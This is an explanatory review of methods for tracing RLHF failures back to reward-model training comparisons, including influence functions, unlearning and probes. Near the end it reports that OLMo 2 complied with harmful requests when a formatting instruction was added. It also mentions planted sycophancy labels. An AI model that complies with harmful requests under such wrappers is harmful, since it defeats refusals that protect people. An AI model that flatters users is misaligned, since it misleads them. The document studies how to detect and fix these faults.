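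The mixture correctly gives most weight to the trousers comparison. But removing the weekend trip, which has no weight, reduces the gap nearly as much as removing the thank-you note. The method also ignores the office comparison, which more than halves the gap. A developer would want to know about it, because adding similar comparisons would help fix the problem.

### Comparisons with negative margins

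The office comparison also contradicts the premise that every feature difference has a high reward. Liu and colleagues reason that because the log-likelihood rises with each margin, training maximises all of them. But raising one margin can lower another, as when the twenty comparisons favouring casual clothes outweighed the ten favouring formal ones and left the ten with negative margins.

Outvoted comparisons are common in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Liu and colleagues used for dialogue. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on this data, each in a different order. For about 25% of the training comparisons, the average margin across the ten models was negative. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found that a public reward model trained on the same data and other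 datasets scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, an earlier version not yet trained on Anthropic's data agreed with the raters, but the later version didn't.

Many of these comparisons seem to have wrong labels. Wang and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by margin and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 comparisons with the highest margins, but only 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 could share the reward models' biases, so this doesn't prove that the raters were wrong. But reward models trained only on the lowest-margin comparisons did worse than chance on held-out data, and reversing those labels improved the models' performance.

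This is a drawback for a method meant to find misleading data. Liu and colleagues give an example of a wrong label from the same dataset, in which the rejected reply to a would-be Amazon seller names specific resources and the preferred one is vague. If other comparisons outweigh that label, its feature difference has a low reward, and closeness to it suggests that a response's reward is low as well. The wrong label may still have raised the reward of a bad answer, since outweighed comparisons change the weights most, but closeness doesn't reveal this. Someone who mainly wants to find wrong labels could sort the comparisons by margin, which takes less computation and doesn't require starting with a bad answer.

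Misleading comparisons with correct labels suit the method better. They can have high margins and still teach the reward model something that doesn't hold for another prompt.

### The comparisons behind the leggings answer

Liu and colleagues published two comparisons that they chose as representative of those the method identified for the leggings answer. In the first, a user asks for comfortable, casual trousers for girls. Raters preferred a reply that suggests leggings or high-waisted trousers, perhaps flared, with a T-shirt or a cropped jacket. The rejected reply suggests jeans, khakis or workout trousers. In the second, a user who can't afford a stylist asks whether to pick out the nicest thing they can find for an interview. The preferred reply says yes if the user already owns nicer clothes, but suggests a stylist if those clothes are worn out. The rejected reply recommends thrift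 stores.

Liu and colleagues think the first comparison misled the model into suggesting casual clothes. They think the second failed to teach formal dress, and that its mention of a stylist may have led the model to suggest stylish clothes.

The trousers comparison resembles the chatbot's answer, which also mentions leggings, flared trousers, a loose-fitting tee and a cropped sweater or jacket, but it may not explain that answer. A reward model passes only scores to the policy, so the policy must already have been able to produce this wording, perhaps because of similar conversations in its SFT data. Both replies in the comparison recommend casual clothes, and their feature difference reflects a preference for leggings over jeans and for a long, chatty reply over a short one. It isn't obvious that this would raise a casual interview answer above a formal one.

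The second comparison is even less convincing. Its preferred reply recommends wearing nicer clothes, which is roughly what the chatbot should have said, and the connection between "stylist" and stylish clothes is a guess.

All this also assumes that the leggings answer has a high reward, and many bad answers do not. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by scoring that answer and a more formal one with their own reward model, but they report no such scores. If the formal answer scored higher, there would be no reward gap in favour of leggings, so neither comparison would need explaining away.

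### Reversing the comparisons

The second half of the method is meant to repair the chatbot. Retraining without the identified comparisons would be expensive, and Liu and colleagues worry that it would also remove lessons that are useful elsewhere, such as the good advice about casual clothes in the trousers comparison. They therefore adjust the existing models in two phases.

In the first phase, reward unlearning, they train the reward model backwards on the identified comparisons S:

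θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L_S(θ_old),

where L_S is the average log-probability of the labels in S and α is the step size. Each step subtracts the push, σ(−m_i) Δ_i, that ordinary training would add.

If continued, such steps have the same effect as relabelling the comparisons, rather than removing them. As the margin falls, the force σ(−m_i) grows, so each step is larger than the last, and the process doesn't stop when the comparison's influence is gone. In the four-comparison example, the method would reverse the trousers, thank-you and weekend comparisons. With a step size of 0.2 on the summed gradient, the weight on each feature goes from 0.50 to 0.34, then 0.11, then −0.23. After two steps, the reward gap between leggings and the shirt has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.33. After three, the shirt gets the higher reward, but unfriendly thank-you notes also get a higher reward than friendly ones.

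The second phase keeps this damage away from other prompts. Starting from the original RLHF policy π₀, training maximises

E over failed prompts [ r_new(x, y) ] − β′ · E over the other prompts [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ],

where r_new is the altered reward and β′ sets the strength of the penalty. The altered reward applies only to the prompts that produced unsatisfactory responses, while the KL penalty holds the policy close to its old behaviour on the rest. Nothing holds the policy close to its old behaviour on the failed prompts themselves. Taken literally, the best solution for each of them is to give all the probability to whichever response scores highest under a reward model that has just been trained backwards. In practice, the limited amount of training and the parameters shared with other prompts prevent this.

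Liu and colleagues use the reward model because, they say, a policy produces single responses and so can't directly unlearn a comparison. But the DPO loss turns a comparison into a gradient for the policy, and reversing that gradient could make the policy unlearn the comparison directly.

### Results of the repair

The experiments used OPT 1.3B and Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's dialogues, and Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with summaries of Reddit posts. These models are now old. Liu and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for SFT, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with either PPO or ReMax.

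Depending on the setting, 121 to 147 of the 500 responses (24% to 29%) were judged unsatisfactory. The method traced them to between 836 and 1,073 comparisons, about seven for each unsatisfactory response and a little over 2% of the reward model's training data.

Liu and colleagues then measured how often each model's responses beat the SFT model's on separate test prompts. Each entry gives the win rate before and after the repair.

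| Setting | PPO, scored by a reward model | PPO, judged by GPT-4 | ReMax, scored by a reward model | ReMax, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.3% → 76.4% | 68.0% → 78.5% | 70.6% → 77.2% | 66.9% → 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 69.8% → 75.8% | 67.5% → 76.5% | 71.4% → 79.3% | 66.8% → 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% | 62.7% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 80.4% |
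| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% | 69.6% → 77.4% | 67.9% → 78.1% |

The win rate rose in all sixteen cases, by 4 to 13 percentage points. For each dataset, the reward model that scored these results had also identified the failures, which is a reason for caution. The risk is limited because the policy never trained on that reward model's scores, and GPT-4, which had no part in selecting the failures, also rated the repaired models as better. But both judges are AI models and may favor the same kinds of answer.

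Liu and colleagues also compared the repaired models with the originals on the 500 prompts. On the failed prompts, the repaired models won 69% to 81% of the time. They present this as evidence of the explanation's fidelity, meaning that the identified training comparisons caused the failures. Because there were so few failed prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. Selection may also inflate the win rates. If the repaired models were compared against the responses that had already failed, the original model would probably also have beaten most of those responses by answering again. In the extreme case where scores don't depend on the prompt, a new response beats one from the bottom 29% about 85% of the time. The test prompts don't have this problem, so their results are better evidence that responses improved.

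Over all 500 prompts, the repaired models won 62% to 79% of the time. Given the share of failed prompts in each setting, they must have won roughly 60% to 78% of the time on the other prompts, where training was supposed to leave the policy nearly unchanged. This suggests that the repair improved responses that were already satisfactory, whereas Liu and colleagues think the lower figures may reflect minor damage to those responses.

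Correcting a few misleading training comparisons related to particular failures should mostly reduce those failures. An improvement nearly everywhere looks more like the effect of additional training, which makes the repair weaker evidence for the explanation.

The repair depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the win rate on the failed prompts rose to between 83% and 92%, but the win rate over all 500 prompts fell to between 32% and 51%. This implies that the new models won only about 10% to 37% of the time on the prompts that had originally gone well. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the failed prompts. The altered reward model may also have contributed, since reversing a comparison such as the one about trousers would make that model worse at judging other answers.

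### The missing comparisons between methods

The repaired models differ from the originals because their reward model has unlearned certain comparisons and their policy has had more training on prompts where it did badly. Running the same second phase with the original reward model would show whether the unlearning contributed to the gains. Repeating the repair with an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons would test whether it matters which ones are unlearned. Liu and colleagues report neither experiment, although both would reuse their existing code and data. Improvement after the repair is their only quantitative test of whether the explanations are correct, so without these controls the results provide little support for them.

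In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model can improve under a reward that carries no information about the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the same model were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. A control therefore has to start from the same policy as the repair. Nobody has shown that random changes to a reward model improve dialogue.

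Unlearning experiments have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which used GRPO to make a model suppress particular knowledge, concludes that better benchmark scores alone don't show that unlearning produced the intended behaviour. An equivalent check for the leggings answer would test whether the chatbot now gives better advice about interviews and still gives good advice about casual trousers. Liu and colleagues publish sample answers from the repaired models, but none to the interview question.

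They would like a chatbot to respond to a user's complaint by finding the responsible comparisons, unlearning them and answering again, but they acknowledge that their method is too slow for this. They also warn that someone could misuse the method to unlearn useful data and keep harmful data. A year after the conference, no other group appears to have published work that replicates or uses the method.

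### How well similarity predicts influence

Without a direct test of the selected comparisons, the best evidence comes from experiments on related methods. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed some of the labels in a set of 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and tried to find them again. In one experiment, they reversed 6.6% of the labels so that raters seemed to prefer longer responses, and in another, 4.2% so that raters seemed to prefer sycophantic ones. They ranked the training comparisons by their distance from a set of clean ones, using nearest neighbours and a second distance measure.

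A useful score for such a ranking is the chance that it places a random planted label above a random untouched one. The distance methods scored about 0.6, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of changing a comparison's weight in training, scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The experiment used the same dataset and basic idea as Liu and colleagues, but it isn't quite a test of their method, which starts from a bad response and looks for a mixture.

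Min and colleagues also asked people to check 100 random comparisons from the original data, and 13 had the wrong label. At that rate, a random set of seven comparisons has a 62% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Finding a wrong label among the comparisons selected for a failed response is therefore weak evidence that the method found the cause.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods of ranking training data on 35 fine-tuned language models. One method used the final layer's features, as Liu and colleagues do, and four used gradients. Methods that used the same kind of information produced similar rankings, but rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with those based on text similarity. The study covered supervised fine-tuning rather than reward models, and the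 disagreement between rankings doesn't show which is right.

It does weaken the case for using a fast similarity search to draw up a shortlist, then estimating each comparison's effect with a method that needs more compute. Schoenegger and Roth advise against shortlisting with a method from a different family, because the shortlist may leave out the items that the second method would have ranked highest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses similarity search to retrieve training data that the model represents in a similar way to its output, but doesn't claim that this data influenced the output. The evidence so far likewise shows only that the comparison about comfortable trousers is similar to the leggings answer, not that it influenced that answer.

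## Estimating the effect of removing a comparison

The direct way to find out whether the trouser comparison influenced the leggings answer is to delete it, retrain the reward model and score the answer again. Testing all 44,800 comparisons this way would take a separate training run for each. An influence function estimates the result of each run from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fitted model, and researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017.

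### Changing the weight of one comparison

Suppose training minimises the average loss over N comparisons. Now give comparison i a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ loss_j(θ) + ε loss_i(θ).

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/N removes comparison i. The influence function is the rate at which θ changes as ε moves away from 0.

At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Adding ε ∇loss_i upsets this balance, and θ moves until the average gradient has changed enough to restore it. For a small movement, that change equals H times the movement, where H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. So

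dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss_i.

For any quantity f that depends on θ, the chain rule then gives

influence of comparison i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss_i.

Removal means ε = −1/N, so it changes f by about ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss_i / N.

In a linear reward model, ∇loss_i is −σ(−m_i) Δ_i. Removing comparison i therefore changes the reward gap between responses a and b by about

−(1/N) σ(−m_i) [ φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) ] · H⁻¹ Δ_i.

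This estimate has the same form as the comparison's contribution in the exact decomposition of the gap, except for the minus sign and H⁻¹ in place of 1/λ. H is large in directions that many comparisons constrain, so H⁻¹ makes the estimate small there. When one of those comparisons is removed, the others keep the weights from changing much. Deleting one of the ten opposing comparisons about clothes therefore changes θ far less than we would expect from its contribution.

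### Checking the formula by hand

In the example of thirty comparisons, twenty favour casual clothes and ten favour formal ones, and training without a penalty gives θ = ln 2. Each comparison has a second derivative of σ(θ) σ(−θ) = 2/9, so H is also 2/9. A comparison that favours formal clothes has a gradient of 2/3, so removing it should raise θ by (2/3) / (2/9) / 30 = 0.100. Retraining on the other 29 gives θ = ln(20/9), an increase of 0.105. For a comparison that favours casual clothes, the estimated change is −0.050 and the exact change is −0.051.

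Relabelling a comparison removes a force of σ(−m_i) and adds one of σ(m_i) in the opposite direction. These always sum to 1, so the estimated change in θ is 0.150 in size for any of the thirty comparisons. If the model already fits a comparison with a margin of 3, relabelling it has about twenty times the estimated effect of removing it.

The formula does less well on the four-comparison example from the previous section, where each comparison is a quarter of the data.

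| Comparison removed | Estimated reward gap | Reward gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.50 |
| Trousers | 0.96 | −0.40 |
| Thank-you note | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| Weekend trip | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Office clothes | 2.45 | 3.39 |

Every estimate has the right sign, and the office comparison, which the method based on similar comparisons left out, has the largest estimated effect. But the formula doesn't predict that removing the trousers comparison would put the shirt ahead of the leggings, because it assumes that H stays the same. The trousers comparison supplied 70% of the curvature that limited how far the weight on casual clothes could move. With tens of thousands of comparisons, removing one is usually a much smaller change.

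### Choosing the quantity to explain

To explain one response, f should be the difference between its reward and the reward of an alternative response to the same prompt, since only such differences affect the optimal policy.

Experiments on pretraining data also support using a difference. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that had taught small language models four grammatical patterns. For two of them, ranking sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence worked only after the researchers subtracted the influence on an incorrect sentence that was identical except for the pattern.

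To explain a class of errors, an investigator can set f to the loss on a validation set, a separate set of comparisons with trusted labels. A training comparison is harmful if giving it more weight raises this loss. For example, an investigator who suspects that a chatbot recommends casual clothes too readily could write comparisons about formal occasions, label the formal answer as preferred in each, and look for the training comparisons that raise the loss on them.

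### Making the calculation affordable

For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Min and colleagues combined several shortcuts to compute influence for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B.

They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to its layers. This left 42 million trainable parameters, but H would still have taken up about 7 petabytes.

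DataInf, a method from 2023, avoids building H. Within each layer, it replaces H with the average of v_j v_jᵀ, where v_j is the gradient of comparison j's loss. It also adds a small constant δ along the diagonal, known as damping, so that the matrix has an inverse. Inverting the average would still be expensive, but each term has a simple inverse:

(v vᵀ + δI)⁻¹ = (1/δ) [ I − v vᵀ / (δ + v · v) ].

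DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average, which reduces the calculation to dot products between gradients but can give a different result. In the example of thirty comparisons, with negligible damping, DataInf would estimate changes of +0.150 and −0.075 instead of +0.100 and −0.050. Both are too large by a factor of 1.5, so the ranking doesn't change, but in a model with many parameters it can.

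Storing the gradients is also a problem, since 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each one by shuffling its entries, flipping signs at random and summing them into 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves dot products. All 100,000 then fit into 24 gigabytes. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 29 hours for DataInf without compression. Compression hardly affected how well the scores detected wrong labels.

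### Finding reversed labels

When Min and colleagues searched for reversed labels, influence functions clearly outperformed distance measures. They scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, where guessing would score 0.5. At equal false-alarm rates, influence functions also detected more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did when asked to judge the responses.

These scores may still disappoint someone who has to read the flagged comparisons. Catching 80% of the labels reversed for length also means flagging 34% of the untouched comparisons. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons, or one in seven, would then have reversed labels. For sycophancy, the share would be about one in sixteen, though some of the untouched comparisons had wrong labels to begin with.

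The top of the ranking is more useful. Min and colleagues scored the original data, with no labels reversed, and had four people check the 100 comparisons that looked most harmful for length. Two of the checkers were on the research team, and none of the four knew the original labels. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

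These results depended heavily on the validation set. The set for length contained only comparisons in which the shorter response was better. When Min and colleagues replaced it with comparisons in which the longer response was better, the detection score fell to 0.20, so reversed labels mostly ranked below untouched ones. The score was only 0.62 when they kept the preference for shorter responses but took the comparisons from a different dataset, with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model. A developer could have the same problem when using validation comparisons based on current users' complaints to search data collected years earlier. However, 50 comparisons were enough when they came from the right source.

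Min and colleagues then reversed the labels that looked most harmful and retrained the reward model. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing 6.3% of the labels raised accuracy from 56% to 72% on validation comparisons where the less sycophantic response was preferred, but lowered it from 74% to 68% where the more sycophantic one was preferred. In the length experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% where the shorter response was better and fell from 45% to 38% where the longer one was. Even the reward model trained on clean data had an average accuracy of only about 49% across these two sets, weighted by their sizes, so the length result is weak evidence of whether the corrections improved the reward model.

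The sycophancy result is more encouraging, because overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%. But the set of comparisons in which the less sycophantic response was preferred had only 171 examples, and Min and colleagues had also used it to choose which labels to reverse. A fairer test would have measured accuracy on new comparisons.

Another simulation used influence scores to train raters. An expert, Alice, and a novice, Bob, judge responses by differently weighted sums of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Bob labels 8,218 comparisons, and Alice labels only 432, which serve as the validation set. The method uses the influence scores to split Bob's comparisons into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then replaces his weights with those that best separate the halves. Bob's agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8 percentage points, while updates based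 on distance measures lowered it. Real raters would be harder to correct, since they may disagree about how correct a response is, and nobody can directly set the weights they use.

### Explaining what each stage of RLHF changed

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used influence scores to explain why RLHF had made some models less trustworthy. They trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B, all now old, on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, using SFT followed by either PPO or DPO. On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions on a test. But agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information increased by 12%. Toxicity barely changed. SFT, which trained the models to imitate the preferred responses, caused most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness.

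To trace these changes, Li and colleagues paired each model's answers from before and after a stage of training. They used DataInf to estimate how each training item affected the loss on these pairs, with the imitation loss for SFT and the DPO loss for DPO. PPO has no loss on individual comparisons, so for that stage they estimated each item's effect on the reward model's preference between the two answers. They averaged the scores over the training data to estimate how much each stage contributed to each change.

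Li and colleagues think these contributions support their method, because high ones tend to accompany large changes in behaviour. But they interpret low or negative contributions as a sign that a few items caused most of the change. If both high and low values fit the theory, the comparison is a weak test of it. They also picked training examples that looked harmful and found that the scores were mostly consistent with that judgment. It would have been a harder test to start from the highest scores and check whether those examples looked harmful.

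The analysis didn't include retraining any model without the high-scoring items. For PPO, it also assumes that the reward model's preferences changed the policy's behaviour.

### Pruning preference data

Developers can also use influence scores to clean up a dataset without starting from a particular failure. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried this on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They trained a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B, estimated each training comparison's influence on 100 validation comparisons, removed the most harmful training comparisons and retrained from the original checkpoint.

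Removing 10% of the data raised test accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain found, but this was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. The task was also unusual, because the summarized posts were left out to save computation, so the reward model couldn't check a summary's accuracy.

They also compared influence functions with gradient similarity, a simpler method that ignores H and takes the dot product of the training and validation gradients. Influence functions were better at finding harmful comparisons, where gradient similarity did about as well as random choice. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% ranked by influence functions left accuracy at about 56%. The two methods mostly picked the same comparisons as most harmful, but their overlap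 on the most helpful was close to chance. These results suggest that including H does not always make the estimates more accurate.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how selecting comparisons affects a policy. They trained small models with DPO, divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by their estimated benefit on a validation set (again ignoring H), and continued training on each third separately. The middle third worked best. The third with the lowest estimated benefit made the models worse on held-out comparisons, while the third with the highest estimated benefit improved a few held-out comparisons a lot but worsened many others. An influence score estimates the effect of a small change in one item's weight, so it may be a poor guide to the result of training at length on many high-scoring items.

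Computing the influence of the 5,000 comparisons took 10 hours for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers replaced influence with two scores that correlate with it and took 5 minutes to compute. One is the difference between a comparison's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set. The other is its margin under DPO's implied reward. Keeping only comparisons in the middle range on both scores left 64% of the data and raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B over its SFT version from 78% to 84%. Training on only the discarded comparisons gave a win rate of 64%. On a much smaller model, selecting comparisons by influence gave a win rate of 85% and selecting them by the faster scores gave 86%, compared with 75% for all the data.

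These large gains show that the method can improve a dataset, but they don't show that it can identify which comparisons caused a given answer. The success of the scores that take little compute suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding comparisons that are very easy or very hard for the model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) goes further and keeps the comparisons with the smallest implied reward gaps. Zhang and colleagues' results indicate that a comparison can help one model and harm another, so influence scores from one reward model may not apply to a different one.

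### Why the estimates can be wrong

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. A linear reward model with an L2 penalty meets these conditions once training has finished. In a deep network, the loss has flat and downward-curving directions, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Li and colleagues argue that their loss functions are convex, which would rule out downward curvature, but the functions are convex in the rewards or log-probabilities, not in the network's parameters.

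*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence functions for neural networks estimate how the trained model would respond to extra weight on a training item. They don't directly predict the result of retraining without it. A comparison that shaped the reward model early in training, and that the model now fits easily, could therefore have a low influence score even if training without it would have produced a different reward model.

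Even a correctly estimated effect may be smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) measure influence with a statistical test that accounts for this randomness. They applied it to instruction-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B and found planted examples that changed the model's opinions.

Damping is another source of error. A little damping is added to make H invertible, but a lot makes H⁻¹ nearly proportional to the identity matrix, which turns the method into gradient similarity. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) retrained 50 models on random subsets of the data and measured how well influence scores predicted the differences between them. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation between predictions and results.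 The best settings varied between datasets and models, and computing the scores from a later checkpoint sometimes made the scores less accurate. Wang, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to choose the damping without retraining. Their experiments used image classifiers and GPT-2, not reward models.

The estimates also depend on which layers are used to compute them. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that a language model's middle attention layers often give more reliable estimates than its embedding layer, and that how scores from different layers are combined affects the results. A reported ranking of comparisons usually reflects several such choices, and different choices could put other comparisons at the top.

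Explanations usually involve several comparisons, but *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it leaves out any interaction between them. In the example of thirty comparisons, the formula gives an increase in θ of 0.50 for removing five of the ten opposing ones, but the exact increase is 0.69. For removing all ten, the formula gives 1.00, but θ would grow without limit. Real preference data contains many overlapping comparisons. If fifty of them teach a reward model that casual clothes suit any occasion, each may have almost no influence because the other forty-nine would still teach it.

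### Can influence functions find a known cause?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retraining them without any sentence that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. The deleted sentences must have mattered for these items, unless the difference came from the randomness of training, which a single run can't rule out.

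For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences with the highest influence came from the deleted set. The share was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a keyword search found every time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, sentences that mention only Paris might help a model a little with a fact about Paris and France. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant data on average, but often not the data one would expect.

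*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, tests whether they can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples mixed with 10,000 harmless ones in a model's fine-tuning data. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one less than 0.01. On Llama 3.2 1B, DataInf scored 0.55, and EK-FAC, which approximates H in more detail, scored 0.61. Simple similarity between the model's internal representations scored 0.76. When the data also included toxic requests with safe refusals, which look much like the unsafe examples, the scores fell to 0.30 for DataInf, 0.33 for EK-FAC and 0.60 for similarity. A classifier built to recognise unsafe text scored about 0.82 in both versions.

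DataInf's scores were almost the same as those from plain dot products of gradients, so its approximation of H seems to have added little. No method was best on every task, but gradient-based methods did better at tracing facts, particularly after the researchers changed names in the data so that matching words no longer revealed the answer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Min and colleagues, where similarity performed much worse. The results probably differ because unsafe text has distinctive content, whereas reversing a label leaves both responses unchanged. A misleading comparison with a correct label, such as the one about trousers, fits neither case, and the benchmark's results don't show which method would find it.

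### From the reward model to the policy

Even a perfect estimate of a change in reward doesn't determine how the policy would change. Removing one opposing comparison from the thirty raises the reward gap by only 0.105, but with β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of a casual answer under the best policy by 2.9. An error of 0.3 in an influence estimate would make the predicted odds wrong by a factor of 20, even if training reached the optimum.

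The studies differ in how far they followed the effects of changing the data.

| Study | Retrained after changing the data | Tested a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Reward model, with flagged labels reversed | No |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Reward model, with flagged comparisons removed | No |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, but only with the full data |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO policies, on selected comparisons | Yes, for overall quality |
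| Jiao and colleagues | Fine-tuned models, with flagged examples removed | Yes, for safety and facts, but without comparisons |

None of them removed the comparisons blamed for a particular kind of answer, retrained the reward model, reran reinforcement learning, and counted how often the policy still gave that kind of answer.

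## Finding the data behind a behaviour with probes and readable features

A single piece of bad advice may depend heavily on accidents of wording. If a chatbot recommends casual clothes for interviews, funerals and court hearings, an investigator can average over many such answers, which cancels out most of what is peculiar to each one. The training comparisons that match the average are more likely to concern the habit of recommending casual clothes than the phrasing of one reply.

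In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, to find the training data behind a bad behaviour. They then removed the comparisons their method picked out, retrained the policy and counted how often the behaviour still occurred.

### From a behaviour to a ranking of comparisons

The method needs two versions of the policy, one from before training on the comparisons and one from after.

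1. Collect prompts to which the earlier model gives an acceptable answer, y₀, and the later model gives a bad one, y₁.
2. Feed both answers to the earlier model. At one chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer to get a(x, y₀) and a(x, y₁), and compute a(x, y₁) − a(x, y₀).
3. Average these differences over all the prompts. The result, v, is the probe.
4. For each comparison, compute d_i = a(x_i, y⁺) − a(x_i, y⁻) with the same model and layer.
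5. Rank the comparisons by cosine similarity, v · d_i / ( ‖v‖ ‖d_i‖ ), which is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

Because v and d_i are both differences, a constant added to every activation cancels out, which was not true of Liu and colleagues' method. In the earlier example with four comparisons, the leggings answer differed from the shirt answer by (2, 1). The cosine similarity with that direction is 0.95 for the weekend trip, 0.89 for the trousers, 0.45 for the thank-you note and −0.95 for the office clothes. The negative score correctly marks the office comparison as working against leggings. But the weekend trip scores higher than the trousers, although removing the trousers comparison changed the reward gap far more. Cosine similarity ignores how large a difference is and how strongly the comparison still influences the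 model.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the model's training data and intermediate versions. The model's DPO training used 378,341 comparisons. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response to each prompt became the preferred one and a random other response became the rejected one, with no human choosing between them.

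Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused them on their own, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts from real users, and GPT-5-mini judged 7.6% of the responses harmful. The figure was about 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

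To build the probe, they generated 8,000 other prompts and kept the 150 where only the later model produced anything toxic, and only with the formatting instruction. They checked the probe by adding it to the earlier model's activations as it wrote. The earlier model then complied with 29% of harmful requests that had a formatting instruction and hardly any that lacked one, so the probe seems to capture this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

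The highest-ranked comparisons mostly involved requests for crude, insulting or otherwise objectionable writing, often with detailed instructions about tone or format. The preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri regard these labels as mistakes, though some are debatable. Some comparisons near the bottom favour refusing requests that most people would find harmless, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. The ranking seems to separate compliance from refusal better than it separates wrong labels from right ones.

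They repeated DPO on altered data, using three ranking methods to choose which comparisons to alter and a random choice as a control. The gradient method is a version of gradient similarity, and the AI judge, GPT-5-mini, ranked comparisons by how much more toxic the preferred response was. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful after retraining. With the original data, it was 7.6%.

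| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 12,000 labels | Swap 30,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Gradient method | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| AI judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Removing the 30,000 comparisons that the probe ranked highest, 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Random removal made little difference, which is good evidence that the selected comparisons helped cause the habit. The swapping result is a little less impressive, because swapping 30,000 random labels also cut harmful responses by 35%. Swapping that many labels lowered scores on a mathematics test by 3 to 4 percentage points however the comparisons were chosen, while removing the comparisons caused no measurable drop.

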